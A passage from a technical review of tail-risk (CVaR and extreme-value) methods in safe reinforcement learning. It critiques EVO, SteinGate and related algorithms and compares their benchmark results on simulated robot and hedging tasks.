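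Davar and colleagues first tested a policy with one parameter $\theta$, drawing costs from a generalized Pareto distribution whose scale was $(\theta - 0.4)^2 + 2$, so the best value was 0.4. They did 50 runs of 500 iterations, sampling 2,000 costs per iteration. At a tail fraction of 0.002, sample averaging used only four of those costs per estimate. POTPG approached the right parameter faster than sample averaging for all three tail shapes they tried (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), and its lead grew as the tail became heavier. Its estimate of CVaR was clearly better only at a shape of 0.8. As they acknowledge, the setting was as favourable to POTPG as possible, because the family of distributions it fitted was exactly the one that generated the costs.

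In the second, more realistic test, a bank has sold an option on a stock and trades each week for 26 weeks to offset the risk. The policy's single parameter is the share of the option's gamma, one kind of risk, that the bank pays to neutralise. The best share for a tail fraction of 0.001 was about 0.60, estimated from a million simulated price paths for each of several values. POTPG then learned from 1,000 or 10,000 paths per iteration. Over 100 runs, its errors were much lower than those of sample averaging, especially with 1,000 paths, where the tail contains a single path. Neither method settled on the true optimum, because both are biased in finite samples.

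POTPG is impractical for neural networks because it needs an extra estimate for every policy parameter. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) avoids these extra estimates by holding the threshold fixed during each update and differentiating the CVaR formula through the sampled losses, which gives the gradient for all parameters at once.

They trained networks to hedge an option that pays out only if the stock rises from 100 to above 140 within 63 trading days, which in their model usually requires a rare upward jump. The tail fraction was again 0.001. The table compares the hedging losses of a network trained with the fitted tail and one trained with empirical CVaR.

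| Test paths | Measure | Empirical CVaR | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary paths | mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| | 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| | maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| 3,000 paths with the top 0.1% of option payoffs | mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| | 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| | maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The improvement on extreme paths is large, and it persisted when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000. But they warn that it does not imply an equal reduction in risk under the original market distribution. When they compared training curves over four runs, the two methods also ended with similar CVaR, the quantity both were trained to minimise, on validation data. The fitted tail mainly made learning faster and steadier during the first 15 or so passes through the data.

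### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same theory to a constraint. Their algorithm, EVO, maximises reward subject to a limit on a high quantile of cost. It takes the mean cost as the threshold, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the costs above it, and requires

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + q \le d ,$$

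where $q$ is a quantile of the fitted excesses. EVO thus amounts to a mean constraint with a safety margin that depends on the tail. For instance, suppose half of all episodes cost more than the mean, and their excesses fit $\sigma = 10$ and $\xi = 0.2$. To cover 90% of all episodes, the margin has to cover 80% of the excesses, which makes $q$ about 19. With a budget of 25, the mean cost may then be at most 6. EVO also replays experiences with unusually high rewards or costs more often during training.

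EVO, rather than the designer, sets the share of episodes to be covered. It raises the share when the mean cost is above the budget and lowers it when the mean is below. A policy that satisfies the condition with a positive margin has a mean below the budget, so this rule keeps shrinking the margin. When the margin reaches zero, only the mean constraint is left. This makes EVO hard to compare with a chance constraint at a stated tolerance.

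The theory is also weaker than the phrase "zero violation" suggests. The main theorem concerns the expected cost after a policy update, not the cost of each episode. According to another theorem, EVO's quantile estimate has lower variance than that of ordinary quantile regression. This theorem assumes that both methods use the same number of samples, but EVO fits only the costs above the mean. In the example above, the formula puts EVO's variance at 44% of the ordinary estimate's. Counting only the episodes with costs above the mean, which are half of the total, raises that to 89%.

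The experiments used a cost budget of 25 and six random seeds on eight simulated tasks, four in navigation and four in running or swimming under a speed limit. EVO's mean cost quickly fell below the budget and stayed there, and its return was comparable to that of constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method that limits mean cost. In one navigation task, CPO had a higher return but exceeded the budget.

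These curves show average cost, so we can't tell from them whether the tail improved. Gao and colleagues also report a score that depends on violations. They divide average return by the sum of a small constant and the share of episodes over budget, then rescale the results so that the methods' scores sum to one.

| Task | EVO | CPO | Sauté RL | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.192 | 0.172 |
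| Car robot, reach goals | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.163 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.250 | 0.132 | 0.245 | 0.129 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.213 | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.180 |

EVO had the highest score in seven of the eight tasks, but its lead over Sauté RL was tiny in several of them. The score depends on return and the frequency of violations, but not on their size. When *SteinGate* reran EVO on the task in the first row, 98.8% of episodes late in training were within budget, against 25.8% for CPO. The average return of those episodes was 3.7 for EVO and 19.2 for CPO, so in that test EVO achieved much of its safety by sacrificing performance on the task.

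Replacing EVO's fitted margin with a constant one kept costs down but reduced return, and removing the extra replay of extreme experiences worsened performance. Gao and colleagues also report that a sample of 10 was enough for EVO in one task, and a little over 20 in another. This is good evidence that the margin keeps mean cost under control, but not that EVO estimates the far tail accurately. A failure that occurs in 1% of episodes has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 episodes. Even a training run of 10 million steps contains only about 10,000 full-length episodes, in which a 1-in-1,000 harm would occur about ten times.

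### When the policy keeps changing

The sample sizes above assume independent episodes from one fixed policy. *SteinGate* argues that each training update shifts the cost distribution, and that correlated trajectories carry less information than the same number of independent ones. These objections apply to bounded test functions as well as to fitted tails, which is why *SteinGate* instead compares costs with a safe reference distribution.

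At 16 episodes per update, 3,000 episodes span about 188 policies. Suppose the first 183 never violate the budget and the last five violate it in 1% of episodes, ten times the limit. There is a 45% chance that the 80 episodes from those five contain no violation, in which case the pooled record would wrongly suggest that the latest policies are safe.

Davar and colleagues use no old data. They draw new episodes and refit the tail at every iteration, which took 2 million simulated costs per run in their first test. A formula can generate that many quickly, but a robot would take much longer. Hedging is also an easy case because the trades don't move the market in these models, so the same price paths can test any policy.

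Gao and colleagues reuse episodes from earlier policies and correct for the change in policy by importance sampling. Their formula multiplies the recorded cost by the ratio of the new policy's probability of an action to the old policy's. This is correct for estimating the mean but not the tail. If a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000 becomes half as likely, the corrected data should contain half as many costs of 1,000. Multiplying by one half instead replaces every cost of 1,000 with a cost of 500, which gives the correct mean but makes the tail look milder than it is.

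Weighting the episodes instead of their costs would fix this, but the right weight for an episode is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If the new policy is 1% more likely to take each of 1,000 recorded actions, the weight is about 21,000, and a single episode can outweigh all the others. Gao and colleagues show that reusing old episodes makes EVO's fitted curve steadier, but the curve can still be wrong.

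After training, the designer can test the final policy on 3,000 new episodes. The 95% confidence then applies to a single policy chosen before the test. If a team tests 20 saved versions, each with a true violation rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, and keeps any that passes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

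## Can costs be certified by comparison with a safe reference distribution?

A batch of 16 episodes usually contains too few bad ones to estimate the tail directly. Yassine Chemingui and colleagues try to avoid the problem with a method called SteinGate, which they presented in August 2026 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in *SteinGate*. Before training, the designer writes down a distribution of costs that would be acceptable, called the safe reference. After each batch, the algorithm measures how far the recorded costs are from that reference. The method rests on a bound of the form

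$$\text{risk under the policy} \;\le\; \text{risk under the reference} + \text{constant} \times \text{discrepancy},$$

where risk means the expected value of a test function $h$, a sigmoid in the experiments. The designer can calculate the first term on the right in advance, and nobody has to fit a curve to rare events.

### Stein's method

The bound comes from a technique that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1972. Let the costs be scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let the reference have density $p$. Its score is the slope of the logarithm of the density, $s(x) = \frac{d}{dx}\log p(x)$. The Stein operator turns any smooth function $f$ into a new function,

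$$(\mathcal{A}f)(x) = f'(x) + s(x)\,f(x) .$$

Multiplying $\mathcal{A}f$ by $p$ gives the derivative of $pf$. The average of $\mathcal{A}f$ under the reference is therefore zero if $pf$ vanishes at both ends of the range. Under another distribution, the average is generally not zero, and its size indicates a mismatch.

SteinGate's default reference contains a Beta(2, 5) distribution, with density $30x(1-x)^4$ and score $1/x - 4/(1-x)$. For $f(x) = x(1-x)$, the operator gives $2 - 7x$. The distribution has mean $2/7$, so the average of $2 - 7x$ under it is zero, as it should be. If a policy's scaled costs average 0.4, the average is instead $2 - 2.8 = -0.8$. This $f$ detects only a difference in means, but other functions detect differences in spread or shape.

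To get from there to a bound on risk, one starts with the test function $h$ and looks for a function $f_h$ that solves the Stein equation,

$$(\mathcal{A}f_h)(x) = h(x) - \mathbb{E}_p[h] .$$

For $h(x) = x$ the solution is $-x(1-x)/7$, and for a sigmoid it is an integral that a computer can evaluate. Averaging both sides over the policy's cost distribution $q$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[h] - \mathbb{E}_p[h] = \mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{A}f_h] .$$

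The Stein discrepancy $\mathrm{SD}(q,p)$ is the largest absolute value that $\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{A}f]$ can take for any $f$ of size at most 1 in a chosen class. If $f_h$ belongs to that class and has size at most $B$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[h] \le \mathbb{E}_p[h] + B\cdot \mathrm{SD}(q,p) .$$

*Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method* (2015) had used such discrepancies to judge how well a set of sample points represents a target distribution. The early versions required solving a linear program. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests*, found a simpler version by taking the functions $f$ from a space defined by a kernel $k(x,y)$, a measure of how similar two values are. The square of the discrepancy is then the average, over pairs of independent costs, of

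$$u(x,y) = s(x)s(y)\,k + s(x)\,\partial_y k + s(y)\,\partial_x k + \partial_x\partial_y k .$$

We can compute this kernelized Stein discrepancy from just the recorded costs and the reference's score, without the density of the policy's own costs, which is unknown.

### A reference in three parts

As described earlier, SteinGate divides each episode cost by the budget and clips the result at 1. The clipped costs tend to pile up at the two ends, because many episodes are free of violations and all those over budget share the value 1. A smooth density cannot represent such piles, so Chemingui and colleagues use a reference with three parts:

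$$p_{\text{ref}} = a_0^\star\,\delta_0 + a_1^\star\,\delta_1 + (1 - a_0^\star - a_1^\star)\,p_{\text{int}} .$$

Here $a_0^\star$ is the share of zero-cost episodes in the reference distribution, $a_1^\star$ is the share of violations it allows, and $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ are point masses at 0 and 1. The interior density $p_{\text{int}}$ describes episodes that use part of the budget. Under Beta(2, 5), the most likely cost is 5, the mean is about 7, and about 11% of episodes have a cost above 12.5.

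The reference is a safety specification, and Chemingui and colleagues stress that it does not estimate what a good policy would do. If no policy can match it, the certificate stays high and the agent keeps reducing cost. They intend this behavior, and suggest that a designer who sees it consider loosening the reference.

The discrepancy has a part for the ends and a part for the interior. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the recorded shares of episodes at 0 and 1, the boundary penalty is

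$$(a_0^\star - a_0)^+ + (a_1 - a_1^\star)^+ ,$$

so extra zero-cost episodes and missing violations carry no penalty. The interior part is the kernelized Stein discrepancy between the remaining costs and $p_{\text{int}}$. The certificate $U$ is the reference risk plus a weighted sum of the two parts.

If $U$ is at most the risk budget $\varepsilon$, the next update improves reward. Otherwise it reduces cost and ignores reward. A Lagrangian method would combine both aims in one update. To address the concern that switching is abrupt, Chemingui and colleagues note that the rule uses a whole batch instead of single episodes, and that the underlying optimizer, CPO, keeps each policy close to the last.

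### One certificate by hand

The published parameters are a Beta(2, 5) interior, a risk budget of 0.10, and weights of 1.0 on the boundary penalty and 0.10 on the interior discrepancy. The sigmoid's parameters, 0.5 and 0.02, are presumably its centre and width. The parameter table omits the reference shares, so we assume $a_0^\star = 0.5$ and $a_1^\star = 0$.

Batch A has 14 zero-cost episodes, one with cost 5 and one with cost 10. The interior costs are 0.2 and 0.4, where the score is 0 and about −4.17 respectively. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.2, $u$ is 25 for the first cost paired with itself, 42.4 for the second paired with itself, and −12.6 for each of the two mixed pairs. The average of the four is about 10.5. Batch B is the same, except that one of the zero-cost episodes has cost 30 instead.

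| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference risk | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Boundary penalty × 1.0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Squared interior discrepancy × 0.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Stein bound | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| Average sigmoid in the batch | 0.0004 | 0.063 |
| Certificate after the override | 0.0004 | 1.23 |
| Next update | improve reward | reduce cost |

Batch A is very safe, but its Stein bound is more than ten times the risk budget. It qualifies for an override, which replaces the bound with the average sigmoid when almost no episode is over budget and the average sigmoid is no higher than the reference risk. Chemingui and colleagues describe the override as a lightweight guard that reduces variance when the costs are clearly safe and the bound is nearly tight.

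With these parameters, the reference risk alone is 0.113, which is above the risk budget of 0.10. Because the penalties are never negative, the Stein bound can never permit a reward update, even for a policy whose costs match the reference perfectly. If the released code follows the published table and algorithm, SteinGate improves reward only when the batch contains essentially no violations and its average sigmoid is at most 0.10. The discrepancy then has no influence on the decision, which depends on a direct average of the test function over a small batch, the estimate that Stein's method was supposed to replace.

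The sigmoid's centre also makes the target much stricter than a mean cost of 25. The centre is at a scaled cost of 0.5, which is a cost of 12.5, or half the budget, and the width of 0.02 is half a unit of cost. In a batch of 16, the algorithm therefore allows one episode clearly above 12.5 and makes a cost-reducing update if there are two.

Part of the trouble is that the algorithm computes reference risk by averaging the sigmoid over the Beta distribution alone, leaving out the point masses. With half of the reference at zero cost, the full reference risk would be about 0.057, which leaves some room below 0.10. Leaving out the point masses can also make the computed risk too low. A reference with 5% violations and no mass at zero has a risk of about 0.157, but the algorithm would compute 0.113.

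Correcting the reference risk would not be enough, because the estimator pairs each cost with itself. Liu and colleagues note that this version is biased and prefer one that omits those pairs. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.2, each self-pair contributes at least 25. With eight interior costs, the expected estimate is above 3 even if the policy's costs match the reference exactly, and this adds more than 0.3 to the certificate.

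The interior comparison also penalizes deviations from the reference in both directions, unlike the boundary penalty. Suppose every interior episode costs 1, which is safer than the reference in any ordinary sense. The score at 0.04 is about 20.8, so the squared discrepancy is above 434 and the certificate rises by more than 43. Defining any mismatch as unsafe is hard to accept here, since the mismatch consists of doing less harm.

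### Results on the control tasks

Chemingui and colleagues trained every method for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost budget of 25. In the Goal tasks, a simulated robot drives to a series of targets while avoiding hazards. In the Circle tasks, it follows a circular path without leaving a safe region. The Point robot is easier to steer than the Car. Each update used 16 episodes in the Goal tasks and 40 in the Circle tasks.

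The first number in each cell is the share of episodes within budget during the last fifth of training. The second is the average return of those episodes.

| Method | PointGoal1 | CarGoal1 | PointCircle1 | CarCircle1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.258 / 19.21 | 0.257 / 22.86 | 0.775 / 47.16 | 0.578 / 18.24 |
| EVO | 0.988 / 3.68 | 0.997 / 3.23 | 0.990 / 44.27 | 0.995 / 15.64 |
| Sauté RL | 0.563 / 14.26 | 0.575 / 17.54 | 0.992 / 41.25 | 0.998 / 14.31 |
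| Simmer | 0.858 / 12.33 | 0.698 / 15.62 | 0.915 / 40.80 | 0.977 / 14.51 |
| SteinGate | 0.987 / 9.77 | 0.998 / 12.65 | 0.992 / 46.15 | 0.997 / 16.77 |

Simmer is related to Sauté RL and varies the safety budget during training. SteinGate stays within budget about as reliably as EVO, which fits an extreme-value curve to costs, and gets more reward on all four tasks. On the Goal tasks, it gets about three to four times as much.

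The comparison with EVO needs some caution. EVO's public code left nine parameters undocumented, so Chemingui and colleagues set them using the EVO paper's description and limited sweeps. Gao and colleagues had found in their own tests that EVO's returns were comparable to CPO's.

Chemingui and colleagues also claim that SteinGate achieves consistently higher returns within budget than Sauté RL and Simmer. Their results support this for the Circle tasks. In both Goal tasks, however, Sauté RL and Simmer have higher returns in the episodes that stay within budget, though fewer of their episodes do. If an episode over budget counts as zero, the average return per episode in PointGoal1 is 10.6 for Simmer, 9.6 for SteinGate and 8.0 for Sauté RL. In CarGoal1, SteinGate has the highest average at 12.6, compared with 10.9 for Simmer.

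CPO's low shares are weaker evidence against it than they appear, because it limits mean cost to 25, and a policy with a mean of exactly 25 may well go over budget in half its episodes. SteinGate's sigmoid penalizes costs above 12.5. The comparison lacks a run of CPO with a budget of about 12, which would show how much of the improvement comes from aiming for a lower cost.

The training curves were similar on four running and swimming tasks with speed limits. CPO's cost oscillated widely, especially for the Ant and HalfCheetah robots. EVO stayed safe but learned more slowly, particularly on Humanoid. Lagrangian methods and two CPO variants also did not reliably stay within budget on the tasks where Chemingui and colleagues tested them.

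They varied three settings:

- **Budget.** On PointGoal1, mean cost settled below budgets of 25 and 40. With a budget of 10 it fluctuated around the limit, with small violations. Return rose with the budget.
- **Reference.** Also on PointGoal1, they replaced Beta(2, 5) with Beta(1, 10) and with a logit-normal distribution. Costs stayed similar, but Beta(1, 10) gave lower returns.
- **Batch size.** On CarGoal1, batches of 8, 16 and 32 episodes all kept costs under control. Large batches made the agent slightly more cautious, and small ones gave noisier results.

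Chemingui and colleagues conclude from the second test that SteinGate depends more on a sensible safety profile than on a particular family of distributions. The override offers a simpler explanation. It requires the average sigmoid to be no higher than the reference risk, which is only about 0.001 under Beta(1, 10). In a batch of 16, a single episode with a cost of 11 or more breaks this condition. The agent then has to use much less of its budget, and its return falls.

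Beta(1, 10) is also an invalid reference for this discrepancy. Liu and colleagues require $pf$ to vanish at both ends of a bounded range, but it doesn't vanish at zero cost, where Beta(1, 10) has a density of 10. With a Gaussian kernel, a policy that matched Beta(1, 10) exactly would have a squared discrepancy of 100 instead of 0. Beta(2, 5) meets the condition because its density is zero at both ends.

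The batch-size result fits the same explanation. The override needs a batch with essentially no violations, which is less likely when batches are larger. At a violation rate of 2%, 85% of batches of 8 contain no violation, but only 52% of batches of 32 do. Larger batches also leave fewer policy updates in the same number of steps, which Chemingui and colleagues mention as another possible cause.

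### Gaps between the bound and the algorithm

The basic inequality is correct, but it uses the discrepancy itself, while the estimator in the appendix computes the squared discrepancy, which is smaller when the discrepancy is below 1. Suppose the reference risk is 0.02, the constant $B$ is 1 and the discrepancy is 0.2. The inequality gives an upper bound of 0.22 on the risk, but using the square gives 0.06. A policy with a true risk of 0.15 could then pass a limit of 0.10. The error may come from notation, since Liu and colleagues define their discrepancy as the square in a footnote.

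Increasing the weight $\lambda$ does not fix this. The squared penalty is at least as large as the one in the inequality only if the discrepancy is at least $B/\lambda$, and a larger $\lambda$ lowers this threshold without removing it. For $B = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.10$, the discrepancy must be at least 10. The penalty is then also at least 10, which is uninformative about a risk that can't exceed 1. In the hand-worked batch, the discrepancy was about 3.2, so squaring made the penalty larger, but a weight of 0.10 still left it below the value the inequality requires for $B = 1$.

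The interior weight in the experiments, 0.10, is too small for the theory in any case. The proposition behind the three-part certificate requires $\lambda$ to be at least 1 and at least $B$, and the appendix's general formula gives an upper limit of about 2.7 on $B$ for Beta(2, 5). That formula also uses a different norm for $f_h$ from the kernel's. If the kernel is Gaussian, its function space contains no exact solution of the Stein equation for a logistic sigmoid, because every function in the space extends smoothly to the whole complex plane and the sigmoid doesn't. The inequality then has no finite constant.

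Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, prove a weaker result that avoids this difficulty. For a broad class of distributions on the whole real line, a sample whose discrepancy tends to zero must converge to the target. This result supports the idea behind SteinGate, but it doesn't give a number to compare with 0.10.

The main theorem concerns policy updates. It says that the new policy's risk is at most $\varepsilon$ with high probability if

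$$\lambda \ge \frac{E}{\underline{D}} ,$$

where $E$ is an allowance for the error in predicting the effect of an update, and $\underline{D}$ is a lower confidence bound on the discrepancy. As the policy approaches the reference, $\underline{D}$ goes to zero and the required $\lambda$ grows without limit. The safest-looking policies thus need the largest weights.

The proof shows why. It assumes that each update leaves a safety margin of $\lambda\underline{D}$ below the risk budget, so the condition only means that the margin must be at least $E$. The discrepancy cancels out, and a designer could set the margin to $E$ without using Stein's method. Checking the margin also requires an estimate of the current policy's expected sigmoid. The published algorithm switches between modes and does not enforce this margin.

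In the experiments, $\underline{D}$ would always be zero, so no finite $\lambda$ would satisfy the theorem. The confidence bound subtracts an error term proportional to the largest possible value of $u$, and at the 5% error level with batches of 16 or 40, this term exceeds any discrepancy the estimator could produce. The allowance $E$ is also large. If an update changes action probabilities by 1% on average over 1,000 steps, $E$ is 20,000 times the largest expected effect of a single changed decision. That effect would have to be below 0.000005 for the margin to fit inside a risk budget of 0.10.

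The certificate uses clipped costs, so it does not reflect how severe violations are. The abstract of *SteinGate* nevertheless claims that the method reduces both the frequency and the severity of violations. The paper's evidence is mean costs and the share of episodes within budget, neither of which isolates severity. Severity may still affect training, because the cost-reducing updates could use the unclipped costs.

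Clipping removes one known weakness of kernel discrepancies. Gorham and Mackey show that in three or more dimensions, discrepancies built on common kernels can miss probability that drifts far into the tails. SteinGate compares costs in one dimension and clips them to a bounded range, so probability cannot drift away in this way.

The comparison also uses only the costs in the batch. If a rare catastrophe does not occur in the batch, the discrepancy is the same as if the catastrophe were impossible.

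## Do tail constraints control the tail in experiments?

Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually report only the mean episode cost, which can't show whether a method controlled the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies on Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs, which estimates CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$. They counted a policy as tail-safe if this average was within the budget of 25.

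They first test five standard algorithms that limit mean cost, using three navigation tasks. PointGoal1 is one of the Goal tasks Chemingui and colleagues used to test SteinGate, and PointGoal2 is a harder version. In PointButton1, the robot has to press the correct button while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles.

| Algorithm | Task | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
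| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The tail costs are 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but only CPO meets the budget on average. The other eight rows exceed it on average too, so they mostly show that the algorithms failed to enforce the mean constraint. SAC-Lagrangian gives a cleaner example in a later test on PointPush1, a pushing task, where its mean cost was 8 and its tail cost was 76.

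### Stricter constraints in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stricter constraints in 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1. Each run used a different configuration and a single random seed.

- **Feasibility gating (13 runs).** A critic predicts whether the agent can still avoid a violation. In most of these designs the prediction sets the price of cost. In one, the agent pursues reward only where the critic predicts safety.
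- **Budget as state (4 runs).** These runs follow Sauté RL, which keeps the remaining budget in the state.
- **Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs).** The critic still predicts mean cost, but the multiplier responds to the tail of the last ten training episodes.
- **Quantile critic (9 runs).** The critic predicts the distribution of remaining cost, and the policy pays for the upper tail of that distribution.

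All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, while CVaR on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, CVaR stayed between 200 and 420. Only 17 of the PointGoal1 policies, including an unconstrained reference policy, went through the 100-episode test, and none was tail-safe.

An agent that has nearly stopped doing its task still has a high-cost tail, which seems odd. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty can't separate useful behavior from dangerous behavior, but they say their results don't isolate the cause. Another possibility is that an inactive robot sometimes comes to rest inside a hazard and incurs a cost at every remaining step. Tetteh and Fleming's plots of cost over time fit this explanation, since the worst navigation episodes accumulate violations over long stretches.

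The tail-driven multiplier also has a noisy signal. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so an empirical CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is the highest cost of the ten. For Policy 2, which costs 100 in a tenth of its episodes, that maximum averages 65, while the true CVaR is 100. This underestimate can't explain the failure, though, because costs this high would still have kept raising the multiplier.

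### Locomotion is easier

The results differ for running robots with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested their own agent, OQ-SAC, on these tasks. It combines a quantile critic with optimistic exploration adapted from ORAC, and uses a fixed penalty on cost, chosen by hand for each task. The table gives return followed by CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, averaged over three seeds (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d).

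| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

A method passes a task only if every seed is tail-safe. OQ-SAC passes three tasks and narrowly fails the fourth, where one of five seeds has a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only mean cost, passes Ant and Walker2d. WCSAC, which penalizes the policy based on estimated CVaR, passes HalfCheetah and Ant, although its return on Ant is negative.

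This version of WCSAC assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, which may partly explain its trouble on Hopper. Tangri and Calliess show that this assumption can fail badly. In two of their tasks, a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as their trained agents' costs would give violation rates of roughly one in a billion and one in ten million. The actual rate was about two million times higher in the first task and thirty thousand times higher in the second.

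Lowering the mean budget also worked in some cases. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with mean budgets of 25, 10 and 5 and judged the results against a tail limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a budget of 10 and a return of 1,693, and on Hopper with a budget of 5 and a return of 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian became tail-safe on Hopper, with a return of 1,319, but not on HalfCheetah at any budget. Each setting had only one seed, so the results show that training with a mean constraint can produce a tail-safe policy, but not that it does so reliably.

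### Frequent safe episodes

Tetteh and Fleming propose that a tail is controllable when the policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. Across 200 episodes per task, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes, with median returns above 2,900. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in return.

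The shape of the cost distribution may matter too. A SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah had one cluster of low-cost episodes and another of very high-cost ones, with 85 of 200 episodes above ten times the budget. On PointButton1, only six of 200 were above that level, but the costs were spread out. Despite the higher count on HalfCheetah, its low-cost cluster shows that the robot can run without speeding, so training can make low-cost episodes more common.

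The proposal is more useful for describing success than for predicting it. If the ten worst of 100 episodes have an average cost of at most 25, at least 91 must be within budget. A tail-safe policy with a high mean return will therefore almost always have frequent safe episodes with good returns. A useful predictor would have to be based on the task, or on a policy that is not yet safe. Tetteh and Fleming call the pattern an association.

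They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one seed and everything else fixed.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail got worse with more hazards, except in the two-hazard run, but no setting kept it within budget, so the test doesn't show a change from a controllable tail to an uncontrollable one. The fixed penalty of 0.06 per unit of cost is also a weak deterrent. Ignoring discounting, an episode with a cost of 41 loses about 2.5 from a return of about 28. A higher penalty might have brought the one-hazard tail within budget.

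The two-hazard run shows that frequency and severity can rank policies differently in practice. It has the highest share of episodes within budget, but its tail cost is nearly three times that of the one-hazard run, and the robot achieves nothing. Its ten worst episodes had a total cost of 1,162, and four of them were within budget, so the six violations must have averaged between 177 and 194. A 7% limit on the exceedance probability would accept this policy and reject the one-hazard policy, which exceeds the budget in 10% of episodes, whereas CVaR favors the one-hazard policy.

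The main limitation is that task type and cost structure vary together. The tail was controlled in every locomotion task and in no navigation task. The robots, rewards and hazards all differ between these two groups, so the experiments can't show which difference matters. The experiments also use few seeds, and each CVaR estimate comes from only ten tail episodes.

### Tail control in a modified navigation task

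McCarthy and colleagues got much better results in navigation with ORAC. They lengthened the simulation steps in PointGoal1 and PointButton1, set episodes to 400 steps and the budget to 10, and trained for 5 million steps with ten seeds. They tested each policy on 100 episodes and measured CVaR over the worst half and the worst quarter. The number after each agent's name is the tail fraction used in training.

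| Agent | PointGoal1: return | worst 50% | worst 25% | PointButton1: return | worst 50% | worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian (mean) | 35.1 | 25.4 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| WCSAC, 0.5 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| ORAC, 0.5 | 34.2 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| WCSAC, 0.25 | 32.1 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| ORAC, 0.25 | 32.8 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

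Replacing the mean constraint with a CVaR constraint at 0.25 cut the cost of the worst quarter by about two thirds. Return fell by less than a tenth on PointGoal1 and by about a quarter to a third on PointButton1. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its limit on mean cost, with means of 15.5 and 19.7, so part of the improvement may come from enforcing a limit at all rather than from using CVaR. The differences between ORAC and WCSAC are small compared with the variation between seeds.

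These results look hard to reconcile with the failures on PointGoal1 above. The budgets are the same per step, since 10 per 400 steps equals 25 per 1,000. With nonnegative costs, CVaR over the worst tenth is between 1 and 2.5 times CVaR over the worst quarter. ORAC's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is therefore between 1 and 2.5 times its budget, and SAC-Lagrangian's is between 3.1 and 7.8 times. SAC-Lagrangian's figure in Tetteh and Fleming is 4.6, inside that range, so the baseline looks similar in both studies. The tail-constrained agents, however, do much better in the modified task. Five times as many training steps, longer simulation steps and a less extreme tail fraction could each have helped.

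In the guarded maze described earlier, with a 10% chance of a guard, ORAC learned the safe long route in eight of ten runs and WCSAC in three. With a 15% chance, ORAC learned it in all ten and WCSAC in six. SAC-Lagrangian always took the short route, which is right under its own constraint because that route's average cost is 3.8 or 4.7 and the limit is 5.

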